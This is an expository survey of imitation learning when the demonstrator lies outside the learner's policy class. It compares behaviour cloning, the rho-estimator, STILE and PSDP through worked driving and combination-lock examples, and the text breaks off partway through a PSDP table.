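# Imitation learning when the demonstrator lies outside the model class: expert resets, local search and hybrid methods

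## Imitating a demonstrator the learner cannot copy exactly

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recorded examples of another agent performing it. Engineers use it for self-driving cars, robot arms and language models. It is useful because showing a robot how to grasp a cup is often simple, while writing a numerical score that rewards good grasping is hard (Foster, Block and Misra, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, 2024). The agent giving the examples may be a person, a hand-written algorithm or another trained model (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, 2025). Research papers call this agent the expert, but "demonstrator" is more neutral, and most of the theory does not require the agent to be good at the task.

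### Episodes, policies and returns

An episode is one attempt at the task and lasts H steps, where H is the horizon. At each step the learner is in a state, which includes everything about the situation that affects what can happen next. The learner takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state, perhaps with some randomness. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, so the total reward for an episode is at most H. The value J(π) is the average total reward per episode under π. Some papers cap the total at 1 instead, which by itself removes a factor of H from every bound.

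In imitation learning, the learner never sees the reward, only trajectories of the states the demonstrator visited and the actions it took. The aim is to make J(π_E) − J(π) small, where J is expected total reward, π_E is the demonstrator's policy and π is the learner's. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) call this difference the imitation gap in *Of Moments and Matching*. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains a predictor to output the demonstrator's action in each recorded state, without interacting with the environment.

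Every method picks its policy from some policy class Π, such as all the policies a given neural network can represent. The problem is realizable if Π contains the demonstrator's policy π_E, and misspecified otherwise. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a slightly weaker definition of realizability, requiring only that some policy in Π produce the same distribution of trajectories as π_E, so the two policies may differ in states the demonstrator never reaches.

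### How a demonstrator ends up outside the class

Often the demonstrator has information that the learner lacks. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of human drivers, who can read a hand gesture at an intersection that a car's perception system may not recognise. Roboticists also create this gap on purpose. They train a walking controller in simulation, using quantities that the real robot's sensors don't measure, and then train a second controller to imitate the first. In simulated locomotion experiments of this kind, *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and Singh, 2025) found that adding motor noise to the demonstrator's training could improve the imitator, so the demonstrator trained for the target environment was not always the best one to copy. The extra information can also come from memory, since a demonstrator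 that acts on the whole history of an episode lies outside a class of policies that use only the present state.

A difference in bodies has the same effect. A humanoid robot cannot reproduce a person's movements exactly because its joints and proportions differ. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues note that the problem can arise even when an operator records the demonstrations by remote control on a robot of the same make and model. Wear and manufacturing tolerances give the two robots different link lengths, so the recorded actions move them slightly differently.

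A learner may also lack the capacity to copy the demonstrator. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, examine a language model with 8 billion parameters trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1-0528, which has 692 billion. They treat such pairs as misspecified. This is reasonable to presume, although the difference in size alone does not prove that the small model cannot represent the large one's behaviour on a given set of questions.

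A learner that cannot distinguish two states must act the same way in both. The driving case gives a simple numerical example. Suppose an episode consists of 100 junctions, each with a police officer who independently signals "go" with probability 0.98 and "stop" with probability 0.02. The demonstrator drives on "go", waits on "stop", and earns 1 point per junction. The learner's camera does not detect the officer, so its policy can drive everywhere, wait everywhere or choose at random, but its action cannot depend on the signal. Driving everywhere disagrees with the demonstrator at 2% of junctions, which is the lowest rate any policy in the class can achieve.

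*Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) identifies the general condition under which copying fails, which is that the demonstrator's actions differ substantially across states the learner cannot tell apart. If the demonstrator took the same action in all of those states, the learner would not need to tell them apart.

### What more data does not repair

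Espinosa-Dice and colleagues attribute the imitation gap to three sources. Optimization error comes from imperfect search within the class, as when training settles on mediocre network weights. Finite-sample error comes from too few demonstrations. For example, a single recorded episode of 100 junctions has a 13% chance of containing no "stop" signal. In the realizable case, Foster and colleagues give the classical rate for this error as roughly log|Π|/n, where |Π| is the number of policies in the class and n is the number of recorded episodes, so the error shrinks as n grows.

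Misspecification error is the error that remains however much data the learner has. A million more episodes would give a more precise estimate of the 2% but would not reduce it. A larger network would not reduce it in this case either, because the network's input does not include the signal.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues say that no better algorithm can reduce this error. That is true of the error of the best policy in the class Π, but an algorithm's own error can be much larger. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, bound the learner's error by C·(smallest error in Π) plus a statistical term that vanishes with more data. The factor C depends on the algorithm, and for ordinary behaviour cloning it can grow with H.

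### Two growth rates

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that a small error rate can lead to a loss that grows with the square of the horizon. If the demonstrator and the learner start in the same state and face the same random outcomes, they stay together until they choose different actions. If they disagree with probability ε at each of the demonstrator's states, the probability that they have separated by step t is at most tε. Once they separate, the learner may lose the full point at every remaining step. Summing tε from t = 1 to H bounds the expected total loss by εH(H+1)/2, which is at most εH².

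With H = 100 and ε = 0.02, εH² is 200 and the sharper sum is 101. Both exceed the 100 points available, so neither bound limits the loss at these values. The true loss can still be large. Suppose a car that drives through a "stop" signal crashes and earns nothing at that junction or afterwards. It earns its point at junction t only if no "stop" signal has appeared at junctions 1 to t, which has probability 0.98^t, so the expected loss over the episode is 57.5 points. The quadratic growth is easier to see at a smaller error rate such as ε = 0.0002, where the loss is about 1 point over 100 junctions and about 4 over 200.

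If the car instead gets a ticket for driving through a "stop" signal, it loses the point for that junction and carries on. With the same learner, demonstrations and ε, the expected number of mistakes is εH = 2, and so is the expected loss.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, prove the general version by comparing two policies. In one, the learner acts for the first t steps and the demonstrator acts for the rest. In the other, the demonstrator takes over one step earlier, so the policies differ only in who acts at step t. If a single wrong action followed by the demonstrator's behaviour lowers the value by at most u, the values of the two policies differ by at most u times the probability of a wrong action at that step. Summing over all H hand-over points bounds the total gap between the demonstrator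 and the learner by uεH.

Later papers call u recoverability. Foster and colleagues define it as the largest drop, over all states, actions and steps, in the demonstrator's expected remaining reward when another action replaces its choice once. Swamy and colleagues describe it intuitively as the number of steps the demonstrator needs to recover from an arbitrary mistake, so a small u means that mistakes are easy to recover from. The value of u is 1 in the world with tickets and 100 in the world with crashes, where uεH is again εH².

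In the bound uεH, ε is the error rate on the states that the *learner* visits. For the car, this makes no difference under tickets, since its mistakes do not affect the officer's next signal. In other environments, a learner can enter a state that no demonstration covers and keep choosing the wrong action, even though one right action would lead back. Swamy and colleagues use a toy environment called LOOP to illustrate errors that continue in this way for the rest of the episode. Their other toy environment, CLIFF, has a state from which there is no escape.

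The other dependence matters more under misspecification, because recoverability describes how well the *demonstrator* would carry on after a slip. A person who stumbles may catch himself with a step that the robot's leg cannot make, so a problem can be recoverable by this definition but not for the robot.

The car also has a choice about which mistakes to make. Suppose each needless wait loses a tenth of a point. Waiting everywhere then disagrees with the demonstrator at 98% of junctions and loses 9.8 points in an average episode. If driving through a "stop" signal leads to a ticket, this is worse than driving everywhere, which loses 2 points. If it leads to a crash, waiting everywhere is far better, because driving everywhere loses 57.5. The demonstrations are the same in both cases, since the demonstrator never drives through a "stop" signal and so never shows what would follow. Espinosa-Dice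 and colleagues base their case for environment interaction on the need for a learner that must make some mistakes to find out which ones are serious.

### Imitation as a game

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) originally meant working out which reward would explain a demonstrator's behaviour. In the methods discussed here, it is a game between two players. One picks the reward function r from a class R under which the demonstrator most outscores the learner. The other improves the learner's policy under that reward by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in the environment. The game is min over π in Π, max over r in R, of J(π_E, r) − J(π, r). If R contains the true reward, a policy that does well against the worst r also does well at the task. Swamy and colleagues assume that Π contains π_E, in which case the game has value zero. Under misspecification the value can be positive,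 and the policy that attains it is the best realizable policy, π* (a symbol that several papers use for the demonstrator instead). Which policy this is depends on R. In the world with crashes, waiting everywhere beats driving everywhere as long as no reward in R subtracts more than a tenth of a point for a needless wait. If R also includes a reward that gives points only for driving on "go", waiting everywhere can fall 98 points short of the demonstrator, and driving everywhere is then better. Somebody must also record the officer's signals during training, since otherwise nobody can evaluate rewards that depend on them. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) makes this objection for hidden information generally.

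### Four measures of error

Guarantees for imitation methods all bound the same gap, but they start from different quantities. Four of these recur.

Per-step disagreement, the ε in the argument above, is how often the learner's action differs from the demonstrator's, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. Demonstrations are enough to estimate it, at least when the policies are deterministic. For randomized policies, it is usually measured by the total variation distance between the two sets of action probabilities (half the sum of the absolute differences). *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) bounds the performance gap by this distance times 2R_max/(1−γ)², where R_max is the largest reward and γ discounts later rewards. Since 1/(1−γ) acts as the horizon, this bound is also quadratic in the horizon.

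The distance between trajectory distributions compares whole episodes. For deterministic policies, the total variation version equals the probability that the learner would depart from the demonstrator at least once along the demonstrator's path. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) measures misspecification by this probability. For the car that drives everywhere, it is 1 − 0.98^100, or 0.87. Rohatgi and colleagues work mostly with the closely related Hellinger distance. They also note that when the state records the full history and total reward is at most 1, the worst-case gap over all rewards equals the total variation distance. That statement has no factor of H, but the distance itself grows over the episode, from 0.02 after one step to 0.87 after 100 in the car example.

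The distance between state-action frequencies compares the share of time each policy spends in each combination of state and action. For the car that drives everywhere, it is 0.02 under tickets and 0.575 under crashes, where the car spends much of an average episode as a wreck. Multiplying by H gives the exact losses, 2 and 57.5. Computing this distance requires running the learner or knowing how the environment behaves. STILE, a method by Espinosa-Dice and colleagues, assumes the environment's behavior is known and has a guarantee in this distance that is linear in the horizon.

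Policy completeness error measures, in units of reward, how far the best one-step improvement available in the policy class Π falls short of the best improvement by any action, averaged over the states where practice begins. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues take the worst case over all policies and rewards in their classes. For the example's single reward, suppose practice begins at the demonstrator's states and the current policy is to drive everywhere. An unrestricted learner would switch to waiting on "stop" only. Under tickets, the restricted learner cannot improve, so it falls short by 0.02 points per junction. Under crashes, it can switch to waiting everywhere. It then falls short of the unrestricted learner only by the tenth of a point at the 98% of junctions that show "go", which averages 0.098 points per junction.

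| Measure | Tickets | Crashes | Multiplier | Resulting bound (tickets / crashes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step disagreement | 0.02 | 0.02 | H² | 200 / 200 |
| Trajectory distance | 0.87 | 0.87 | H | 87 / 87 |
| State-action frequency distance | 0.02 | 0.575 | H | 2 / 57.5 |
| Policy completeness error | 0.02 | 0.098 | H | 2 / 9.8 |

The first three rows concern the car that drives everywhere. The last row gives only the misspecification part of a bound on whatever policy a search method finds. Under crashes, that policy may differ from driving everywhere and perform better.

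The power of H is therefore a poor basis for ranking guarantees. Three of the four bounds are linear in H, yet under crashes they come to 87, 57.5 and 9.8. A bound that is linear in frequency distance can include a second factor of H because the distance itself can grow with H, as it does here, where the same 2% disagreement became a distance of 0.575. Policy completeness error can also be as large as H, which makes H times that error quadratic in H.

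A large distance need not mean a large loss, either. Zhang and colleagues compared the two DeepSeek models on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, with 840 responses from each. The response lengths alone showed that the total variation distance was at least 30%, so any bound on the accuracy gap based on this distance would be at least 30 points, but the measured gap was 5.46 points.

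## What can be learned from demonstrations alone

Behaviour cloning needs only recorded demonstrations and takes about as much computation as ordinary supervised training. A method that needs more is worth using only if it produces a better policy. How hard behaviour cloning is to beat depends mostly on whether the policy class contains the demonstrator.

### When the class contains the demonstrator

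Behaviour cloning has a reputation for doing badly on long tasks because of Ross and Bagnell's εH² bound. Foster and colleagues showed that this reputation is largely undeserved when the demonstrator is realizable and training minimises the logarithmic loss. For each recorded action this loss is ln(1/p), where p is the probability that the learner's policy gives to that action, and training minimises the sum over every step of every episode. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so training selects the policy that makes the whole recorded episodes most probable. Language models learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) with the same loss.

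Older analyses began with the rate at which the learner disagrees with the demonstrator per step, which is of order log|Π|/n for n episodes. In an episode of H steps, the chance of at least one disagreement could be H times as large, and one disagreement could lose the whole reward. Foster and colleagues directly bound the chance of any disagreement in an episode and show that it is also of order log|Π|/n, with no factor of H. If the demonstrator is deterministic and the total reward in an episode is at most R, the lost reward is at most 8R·log(2|Π|/δ)/n with probability 1 − δ. For a million candidate policies, 1,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, this bound is 14% of R, whether episodes last 100 steps or 10,000.

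The proof uses the fact that the learner and the demonstrator would choose different actions at least once in the same fraction of episodes, whichever of them is acting. This holds because both policies follow the same path until they first disagree. An error rate measured on the demonstrator's states is therefore also valid on the learner's states, as long as it counts episodes with at least one disagreement and not individual steps.

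When every step can give a reward of 1, R equals H and the bound is linear in the horizon, provided that |Π| does not grow with H. A network that applies the same weights at every step meets this condition, but a class with a separate policy for each step does not. With ten candidates for each of 100 steps, |Π| is 10^100 and log|Π| is 230, compared with 2.3 for ten policies that are each used at every step. Because log|Π| then grows linearly with H, the bound is quadratic again.

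Randomness in the demonstrator also makes the problem harder. The worst-case bound is then of order H·√(log|Π|/n), so the number of demonstrations needed to keep the loss below a fixed number of points grows as H². Foster and colleagues prove that no imitation method can avoid this in general, though the bound shrinks when the demonstrator's random choices make little difference to its reward. A demonstrator with some randomness is probably the more relevant case for human demonstrations, because people seldom do a task the same way twice.

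More access to the demonstrator doesn't help much in the deterministic case either. The same paper constructs a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every method loses at least a constant times H/n, even if it can query the demonstrator during training and the recoverability u is 1. Querying can still help for particular policy classes, such as those with a separate policy for each step.

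Foster and colleagues used policies trained by reinforcement learning as the demonstrators in their experiments. They cloned these policies at several episode lengths in Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and in the Atari game BeamRider, and rescaled the rewards so that longer episodes did not earn more just by being longer. The performance gap between the clone and the demonstrator stayed flat as episodes got longer in Walker2d and shrank slightly in BeamRider. A simplified test with language models gave a similar but less clean result.

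### Pricing misspecification

Rohatgi and colleagues extend this analysis to a demonstrator outside the class by measuring error with D², the squared Hellinger distance between two policies' distributions over whole episodes. D² is the sum of (√p − √q)² over all possible episodes, where p and q are an episode's probabilities under the two policies. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when they have no episode in common. For the car that drives through every junction, D² is 0.04 after one junction and 1.73 after 100. If the total reward in an episode is at most 1, the lost reward is at most D.

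In this distance, their bound with the algorithm-dependent factor C, now written C_apx, reads

D²(learner, demonstrator) ≤ C_apx · min over π in Π of D²(π, demonstrator) + statistical error,

The approximation factor C_apx is how many times worse the learner may be than the best policy in the class, even with unlimited data. With a factor of 1, the algorithm would add nothing to the unavoidable error.

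For log loss, C_apx is at least of order H. Suppose the best policy in the class has D² = 0.0001 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. Leaving constants aside, log loss can then return a policy with D² of about 0.1. The bound on lost reward scales with the square root of D², so it grows by a factor of only √H, but that still raises it from 0.01 for the best policy to about 0.32.

### Why log loss picks the wrong policy

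A small example reproduces these numbers. Suppose a demonstrator answers yes-or-no questions in 1,000 tokens, the last of which is the verdict. One question in 20,000 is in Welsh, and the rest are in English. The class contains two models. The monolingual model reproduces every English answer exactly, but on a Welsh question it gives each correct token a probability of 0.1. The bilingual model reproduces everything exactly except the verdict on English questions, which it gets right with probability 0.9.

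The monolingual model is the better choice, since it fails on 0.005% of questions and the bilingual model fails on 10%. Their squared Hellinger distances from the demonstrator are 0.0001 and 0.103. But a Welsh answer adds ln(10) to the monolingual model's log loss at each of 1,000 tokens, or 2,303 in total, which averages 0.115 per question over the whole mix. The bilingual model's wrong verdicts add an average of 0.105 to its log loss. With unlimited data, minimizing log loss therefore selects the bilingual model, whose squared distance is about 1,000 times as large.

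Which model log loss selects depends on the length of the answers. At 500 tokens, the monolingual model's average loss would be 0.058, and log loss would select it. Log loss penalizes a failure again at every remaining step, although an episode that has already failed can hardly get worse. Hellinger distance counts the failed episode once.

If the monolingual model instead gave a correct Welsh token a probability of zero, a single Welsh question in the data would make its loss infinite. Minimizing log loss would then select a bilingual model even if it got 99% of its English verdicts wrong. Welsh questions can be arbitrarily rare, so no finite C_apx covers this case. Rohatgi and colleagues exclude it by assuming that the demonstrator's probability for an action is at most W times the learner's. In the example, W is 10. Under this assumption they prove a factor of order H·log(W)/δ, where δ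 is the probability that the guarantee fails. A cruder calculation using the χ²-divergence, a different measure of distance, would give a factor of about W^H, or 10^1000 here.

The division by δ accounts for unlucky draws of a finite dataset. A set of 10,000 questions has a 39% chance of containing at least one in Welsh. One Welsh question adds 2,303 to the monolingual model's loss, while about 10,000 English questions add 1,054 to the bilingual model's. Minimizing log loss therefore wrongly selects the bilingual model in 39% of datasets of this size.

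### Repairs that still use only recorded data

The demonstrations contain enough information to do better. Rohatgi and colleagues adapt the ρ-estimator, a method that Baraud and Birgé developed in statistics, and obtain a C_apx that is a constant, independent of H and W. It compares policies in pairs. For policies π and π′ and one recorded episode, let x be the probability that π gives to all the recorded actions divided by the probability that π′ gives to them. The episode then counts

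τ(x) = (√(1/x) − 1) / (√(1/x) + 1),

which is close to −1 if π makes the episode far more probable, 0 if the two are equal, and close to +1 if π′ makes it far more probable. Adding up the episodes gives the result of π against π′. The ρ-estimator returns the policy whose worst result against any rival is lowest.

No episode can count for more than 1, however long it is. In the example, when the monolingual model is compared with the bilingual one, each English question adds −0.026 to the total and each Welsh question adds +1. Over 10,000 questions with one in Welsh, the total is about −262, which strongly favors the monolingual model.

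The drawback of the ρ-estimator is that it is hard to optimise. Behaviour cloning minimises one sum, which gradient descent handles well, but the ρ-estimator needs a minimum over policies of a maximum over policies, applied to products of H ratios. Rohatgi and colleagues call it impractical compared with log loss. For a short list of candidate policies it takes little compute, because a program can compare every pair.

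A boosted version of behaviour cloning splits the data into parts, trains a separate policy by log loss on each part in one half of the data, and uses the ρ-estimator on the other half to choose among those policies. With eight parts, the 10,000 questions give four training sets of 1,250, each with a 6% chance of containing a Welsh question. The chance that all four training runs select the bilingual model is then about 1 in 70,000, down from 39% for a single run. Boosting removes the division by δ but leaves the factor H·log(W). But with enough data, every part contains Welsh questions, and all four runs select the bilingual model again.

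A further modification, smoothed log loss, handles probabilities near zero by replacing the learner's probability for each recorded action with a weighted average, with weight 1 − λ on the learner's probability and λ on the demonstrator's. With λ = 1/(H²n), the factor becomes H·log(Hn)/δ, which does not depend on W. For 1,000 tokens and 10,000 questions, λ is 10^−10, so a token that the demonstrator was certain to produce can add at most 23 to the loss, whereas before it could add infinitely much. The method requires the probability that the demonstrator gave to each recorded action. An engineer who trains a small language model on a large one's outputs can record these probabilities if the large model exposes them, but nobody can record them for a human driver.

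A constant C_apx does not guarantee a small loss on a long task, because the best squared distance in the class can grow with H, as it does for the car that cannot detect the officer. The ρ-estimator's guarantee then allows it to lose the entire reward, even in the world with tickets, where driving everywhere loses only 2 points out of 100. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee of this form may not be meaningful for language-model training, where the misspecification may be large.

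### What a faster method can hope for

Every fix that keeps the form of behaviour cloning still has a factor of about H. Rohatgi and colleagues show that this factor is not specific to log loss. They consider any learner that chooses its policy one step at a time. When it chooses the policy for step h, it may know exactly how the demonstrator behaves up to that step, but nothing about later steps. If the class has a separate policy for each step, minimising any sum of per-step losses works this way. So does the Forward algorithm, an early method that asks the demonstrator for labels during training. For every such learner there is a demonstrator for which the expected squared distance is at least of order H times the best in the class, even with unlimited data.

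The phrase "any per-step objective must suffer a factor of H" overstates the barrier in practice. In the construction, the best policy in the class has a squared distance of only 2^−H. For a 20-step task this is about one in a million, and multiplying it by 20 still leaves a negligible error. The theorem rules out a general proof of a better factor, but it does not show that every per-step loss amplifies misspecification of a realistic size. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave a stronger construction as an open problem. The evidence is firmer for log loss, since the Welsh example does not depend on such tiny numbers.

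Rohatgi and colleagues study whether, for autoregressive linear models, an efficient algorithm of a different form could get close to the ρ-estimator. Such a model scores each possible next token by a weighted sum of fixed features of the text so far and converts the scores into probabilities. It is like the last layer of a language model with the earlier layers frozen. Log loss is easy to minimise for these models, and boosted behaviour cloning achieves a factor of order H in polynomial time when the scores are bounded and the vocabulary is small.

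Improving on this substantially would break a cryptographic assumption called learning parity with noise. The assumption concerns random strings of bits, each with a label. Either all the labels are coin tosses, or each is the parity (odd or even) of the same hidden subset of the bits, flipped some of the time. Cryptographers believe that no fast algorithm can tell which. Rohatgi and colleagues hide such a parity in the demonstrator's text, spread over the H steps so that each step on its own looks almost random. Roughly speaking, a polynomial-time learner whose C_apx grew more slowly than every power of H would find the parity. The result covers learners that return a policy outside the linear class, but not learners that can see the demonstrator's probabilities. It also does not rule out a factor such as √H, which would be a real improvement.

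There is one positive result in this gap, for a vocabulary of only two tokens. An algorithm can cut the sequence into blocks of K tokens and apply a relaxed form of the ρ-estimator to each block. Each of the H/K blocks contributes a constant factor, so C_apx is of order H/K. With H = 1,000 and K = 10, C_apx falls from about 1,000 to about 100.

The learner needs a very large number of demonstrations as well as heavy computation, because the required number of episodes has an exponent proportional to K. Even if the unstated constant in that exponent is 1, reaching an accuracy of 0.01 with K = 10 takes more than 10^80 episodes. For now, the result proves only that the trade-off exists.

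### Choosing a policy by tournament

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues' method, STILE (Scheffé Tournament Imitation Learning), looks for the policy whose state-action frequencies best match the demonstrations. It requires known dynamics as well as demonstrations. It uses the dynamics to calculate the frequencies d^π of every policy π in the class, so it needs no trial and error.

For each pair of policies, STILE constructs a witness function, the function with values between −1 and +1 whose averages under the two policies differ most. It equals +1 where one policy goes more often and −1 where the other does. A policy's score is the largest difference, across all witness functions, between the function's average under that policy and its average in the demonstrations. STILE returns the policy with the lowest score.

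The guarantee for a demonstrator outside the class is

V(demonstrator) − V(learner) ≤ 3/(1−γ) · min over π in Π of ‖d^π − d^(π_E)‖₁ + statistical error.

Here V is the expected total reward, 1/(1−γ) acts as the horizon, and ‖·‖₁ sums the absolute differences in frequency, so it is twice the state-action distance used earlier for the car. The statistical error is of order 1/(1−γ) times √(log|Π|/N), where N is the number of recorded state-action pairs.

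The factor 3 comes from applying the triangle inequality through the best policy in the class, which lies at some distance m from the demonstrator. The distance from STILE's choice to the demonstrator is at most m plus the distance from STILE's choice to the best policy. A witness function measures this last distance, and the function's average over the demonstrations splits it into two parts. The first is at most m because the best policy is within m of the demonstrator, and the second is at most m because STILE's choice scored no worse than the best policy. The total is at most 3m, plus sampling error.

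The bound is linear in the horizon, and Espinosa-Dice and colleagues call STILE statistically optimal. But m is a frequency distance, so it can itself grow in proportion to H. In the world with crashes, at the low error rate of 0.0002, driving everywhere gives m = 0.02 over 100 junctions and m = 0.04 over 200, because the car spends a larger share of a longer episode wrecked. With H in place of 1/(1−γ), the misspecification term quadruples from 6 points at 100 junctions to 24 at 200, as does the actual loss when the horizon doubles.

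STILE can also select a policy that does badly at the task. In the earlier example with crashes and "stop" signals at 2% of junctions, suppose that the class contains only driving everywhere and waiting everywhere. The witness function for this pair is +1 when the car is driving or wrecked and −1 when it is waiting. It averages 0.96 under the demonstrator, 1 under driving and −1 under waiting, so driving scores 0.04 and waiting scores 1.96. STILE selects driving because its score is lower, but driving loses 57.5 points and waiting would lose only 9.8. This result is consistent with STILE's guarantee, since driving does have frequencies closer to the demonstrator's, at a distance of 1.15 against 1.96 for waiting. The guarantee only bounds the loss at 345 points, which is more than the 100 points the task offers.

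Comparing every pair is feasible for a few thousand policies, but not for every possible setting of a neural network's parameters. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues present STILE as evidence that the demonstrations contain enough information, but their experiments test other methods.

None of the methods in the table takes a step in the environment, and every guarantee in it allows a demonstrator outside the class.

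| Method | Factor on the best error in the class | Error measure | Needed besides demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss behaviour cloning | H·log(W)/δ; no limit if W is infinite | Squared Hellinger, whole episodes | Nothing |
| Boosted behaviour cloning | H·log(W) | Squared Hellinger, whole episodes | Nothing |
| Smoothed log loss | H·log(Hn)/δ | Squared Hellinger, whole episodes | The demonstrator's action probabilities |
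| ρ-estimator | Constant | Squared Hellinger, whole episodes | An impractical min-max search |
| ρ-estimator in blocks of K | H/K | Squared Hellinger, whole episodes | Two-token vocabulary, linear model, exponential data in K |
| STILE | 3, then multiplied by the horizon | State-action frequencies | Known dynamics, comparison of every pair |

### Does misspecification cause the growth in practice?

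In theory, cloning error should grow with the horizon when the learner cannot represent the demonstrator, and grow much less when it can. Song and colleagues tested the first case in three simulated locomotion tasks, with a walker, a dog and a humanoid. They trained each demonstrator by reinforcement learning with access to the simulator's full state. The learner saw only the three most recent camera images and minimised the squared difference between its actions and the demonstrator's.

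Song and colleagues compared behaviour cloning with DAgger, which has the demonstrator label the states that the learner reaches. They varied the horizon from 50 to 450 steps, with five runs per horizon and task. They rescaled rewards so that an episode's total reward was at most 1, then divided the reward gap between demonstrator and learner by the average action-prediction error. On this scale, a loss that grew only in proportion to the horizon would appear as a flat line. The line for behaviour cloning rose strongly with the horizon, while DAgger's rose less, which they attribute to recoverability.

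They contrast this with the flat results of Foster and colleagues in similar tasks where the learner could represent the demonstrator, and conclude that misspecification "may be the more fundamental source" of horizon dependence than sampling error. The inference is plausible, but it rests on comparing two papers that differ in more than realizability. Learning from images is harder than learning from joint positions, so the image-based learner may also have had more sampling and optimization error. A cleaner test would be to train the same learner in the same tasks with and without the full state, and to check whether the slope persists with much more data. Song and colleagues list 2,000 episodes as their setting for behaviour cloning, after considering 1,000 and 5,000, so more data may have helped little.

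They do have separate evidence that the images leave out part of the simulator's state. They trained networks to predict that state from up to five recent images. The error was 0.006 for the angle of the left elbow but 0.82 for the angular velocity of the left ankle, where always guessing the average would give an error of about 1. A walking controller presumably needs both. They acknowledge that the networks' limited capacity could explain part of this error.

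Song and colleagues also give a condition under which even the best policy in the class gets worse as the horizon grows, whatever the loss function. Suppose each observation is corrupted with probability δ. If the environment changes at random from step to step, earlier observations may carry no information about the present state. Song and colleagues construct a case in which every policy in the class has a total variation distance from the demonstrator of at least order δH (until it reaches a constant), however many past images it uses. If the environment is deterministic, past images do help, and a version of the Forward algorithm has a loss of order δ plus 2H√S·(8δ)^(L/2), where S is the number of states and L the number of images. With δ = 0.001, S = 100 and H = 450, the term that grows with the horizon exceeds 1 for three images, which makes it useless, and falls to 0.005 for six.

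Adding motor noise to the demonstrator's training can reduce the mismatch. Song and colleagues tested this on dog and humanoid tasks with motor noise of standard deviation 0.2. They trained demonstrators at five noise levels from 0.1 to 0.5 and distilled each with DAgger. Some of the demonstrators trained with noise above 0.2 were easier to predict from images, and their imitators improved substantially on the humanoid task and modestly on the dog task. The advantage disappeared when the target environment had no motor noise.

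They also compared DAgger with reinforcement learning from the same kind of image input, at noise levels of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. More images did not help DAgger but sometimes helped reinforcement learning, which outperformed DAgger at the higher noise levels. Reinforcement learning took longer to train and learned from the true reward, which an imitation learner does not have.

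## Policy search from supplied starting states, and when it fails

When a crash ends the episode, the car that cannot detect the officer's signal does far better by waiting than by driving. The recordings never show the demonstrator waiting at a "go" signal, so the learner has to discover this behaviour by trial and error. Imitation methods that learn by trial and error borrow their search procedure from reinforcement learning, where the learner observes its reward. The procedure has a strong guarantee only under two conditions, and it can do very badly when one of them fails.

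### What search costs without help

Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, study how to find a policy whose value is within ε of the best in a class Π that may not contain an optimal policy. They cite Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), who showed that for some classes every method needs on the order of min{A^H, |Π|, SA}/ε² samples, where A is the number of actions, S is the number of states and the total reward in an episode is at most 1.

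Three simple methods each roughly match one of the three terms. The first plays random actions and judges each policy by the episodes that happen to agree with it. The second tries every policy in turn, and the third learns about every state separately. The first is impractical because only one random episode in A^H agrees with a given policy, and with two actions and 100 steps, A^H is about 10^30. The other two are no more practical for a neural network that sees camera images.

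Suppose a combination lock has a code of 100 digits, each 0 or 1, and opens only if all of them are right. A learner that starts from the first digit gets no reward until it guesses the whole code. If it instead starts with the first 99 digits correctly entered, it can find the last digit in two tries. It can then start with the first 98 digits entered and try both values for digit 99, each time followed by the last digit, which it has already found. Working backward this way, it can find the whole code in 200 tries.

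Some policy classes are easy to search even without this kind of help. Jia and colleagues define the spanning capacity of Π as the largest number of state-action pairs that its policies can reach at any one step in any deterministic environment. In one example, each policy takes action 1 in a single state and action 0 everywhere else. Such a policy departs from action 0 at most once per episode, so over 100 steps the spanning capacity is at most 101. For the class of all action sequences, it is 2^100. They prove that the number of samples needed with a simulator matches the spanning capacity, up to factors of log|Π| and powers of H. But the spanning capacity is exponentially large even for linear policies, so most learners need help from outside the class.

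### Working backwards from the last step

Policy Search by Dynamic Programming (PSDP), which Bagnell, Kakade and colleagues introduced in 2003, solves the general problem with the same approach used for the lock. For each step h, it needs a reset distribution μ_h from which to draw starting states.

PSDP starts with the last step, H. The learner begins n practice rollouts at states from μ_H, takes a random action in each, and records the reward. It then selects the policy in Π that earned the most reward in the rollouts where the random action matched the policy's choice. For step H − 1, the learner begins at states from μ_(H−1), takes one random action, and then follows the policy it selected for step H. It continues back to the first step, selecting a separate policy for each step. Each selection is a one-step problem because the learner has already chosen the policies for all later steps.

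Suppose that a crash ends the car's episode, a needless wait loses a tenth of a point, and practice begins at junctions that the car has reached intact. At the last junction, driving crashes 2% of the time, so it earns 0.98 points on average. Waiting earns 0.9 on "go" and 1 on "stop", or 0.902 on average, so PSDP selects driving. A crash there loses only one point, but a crash at an earlier junction also loses everything that would have followed. If the remaining junctions are worth V, driving earns 0.98 × (1 + V) and waiting earns 0.902 + V, so waiting becomes better once V exceeds 3.9.

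| Junctions left | Value of driving now | Value of waiting now | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.980 | 0.902 | Drive |
| 2 | 1.940 | 1.882 | Drive |
| 3 | 2.882 | 2.842 | Drive |
| 4 | 3.804 | 3.784 | Drive |
| 5 | 4.708 | 4.706 | Drive |
| 6 | 5.594 | 5.610 | Wait |

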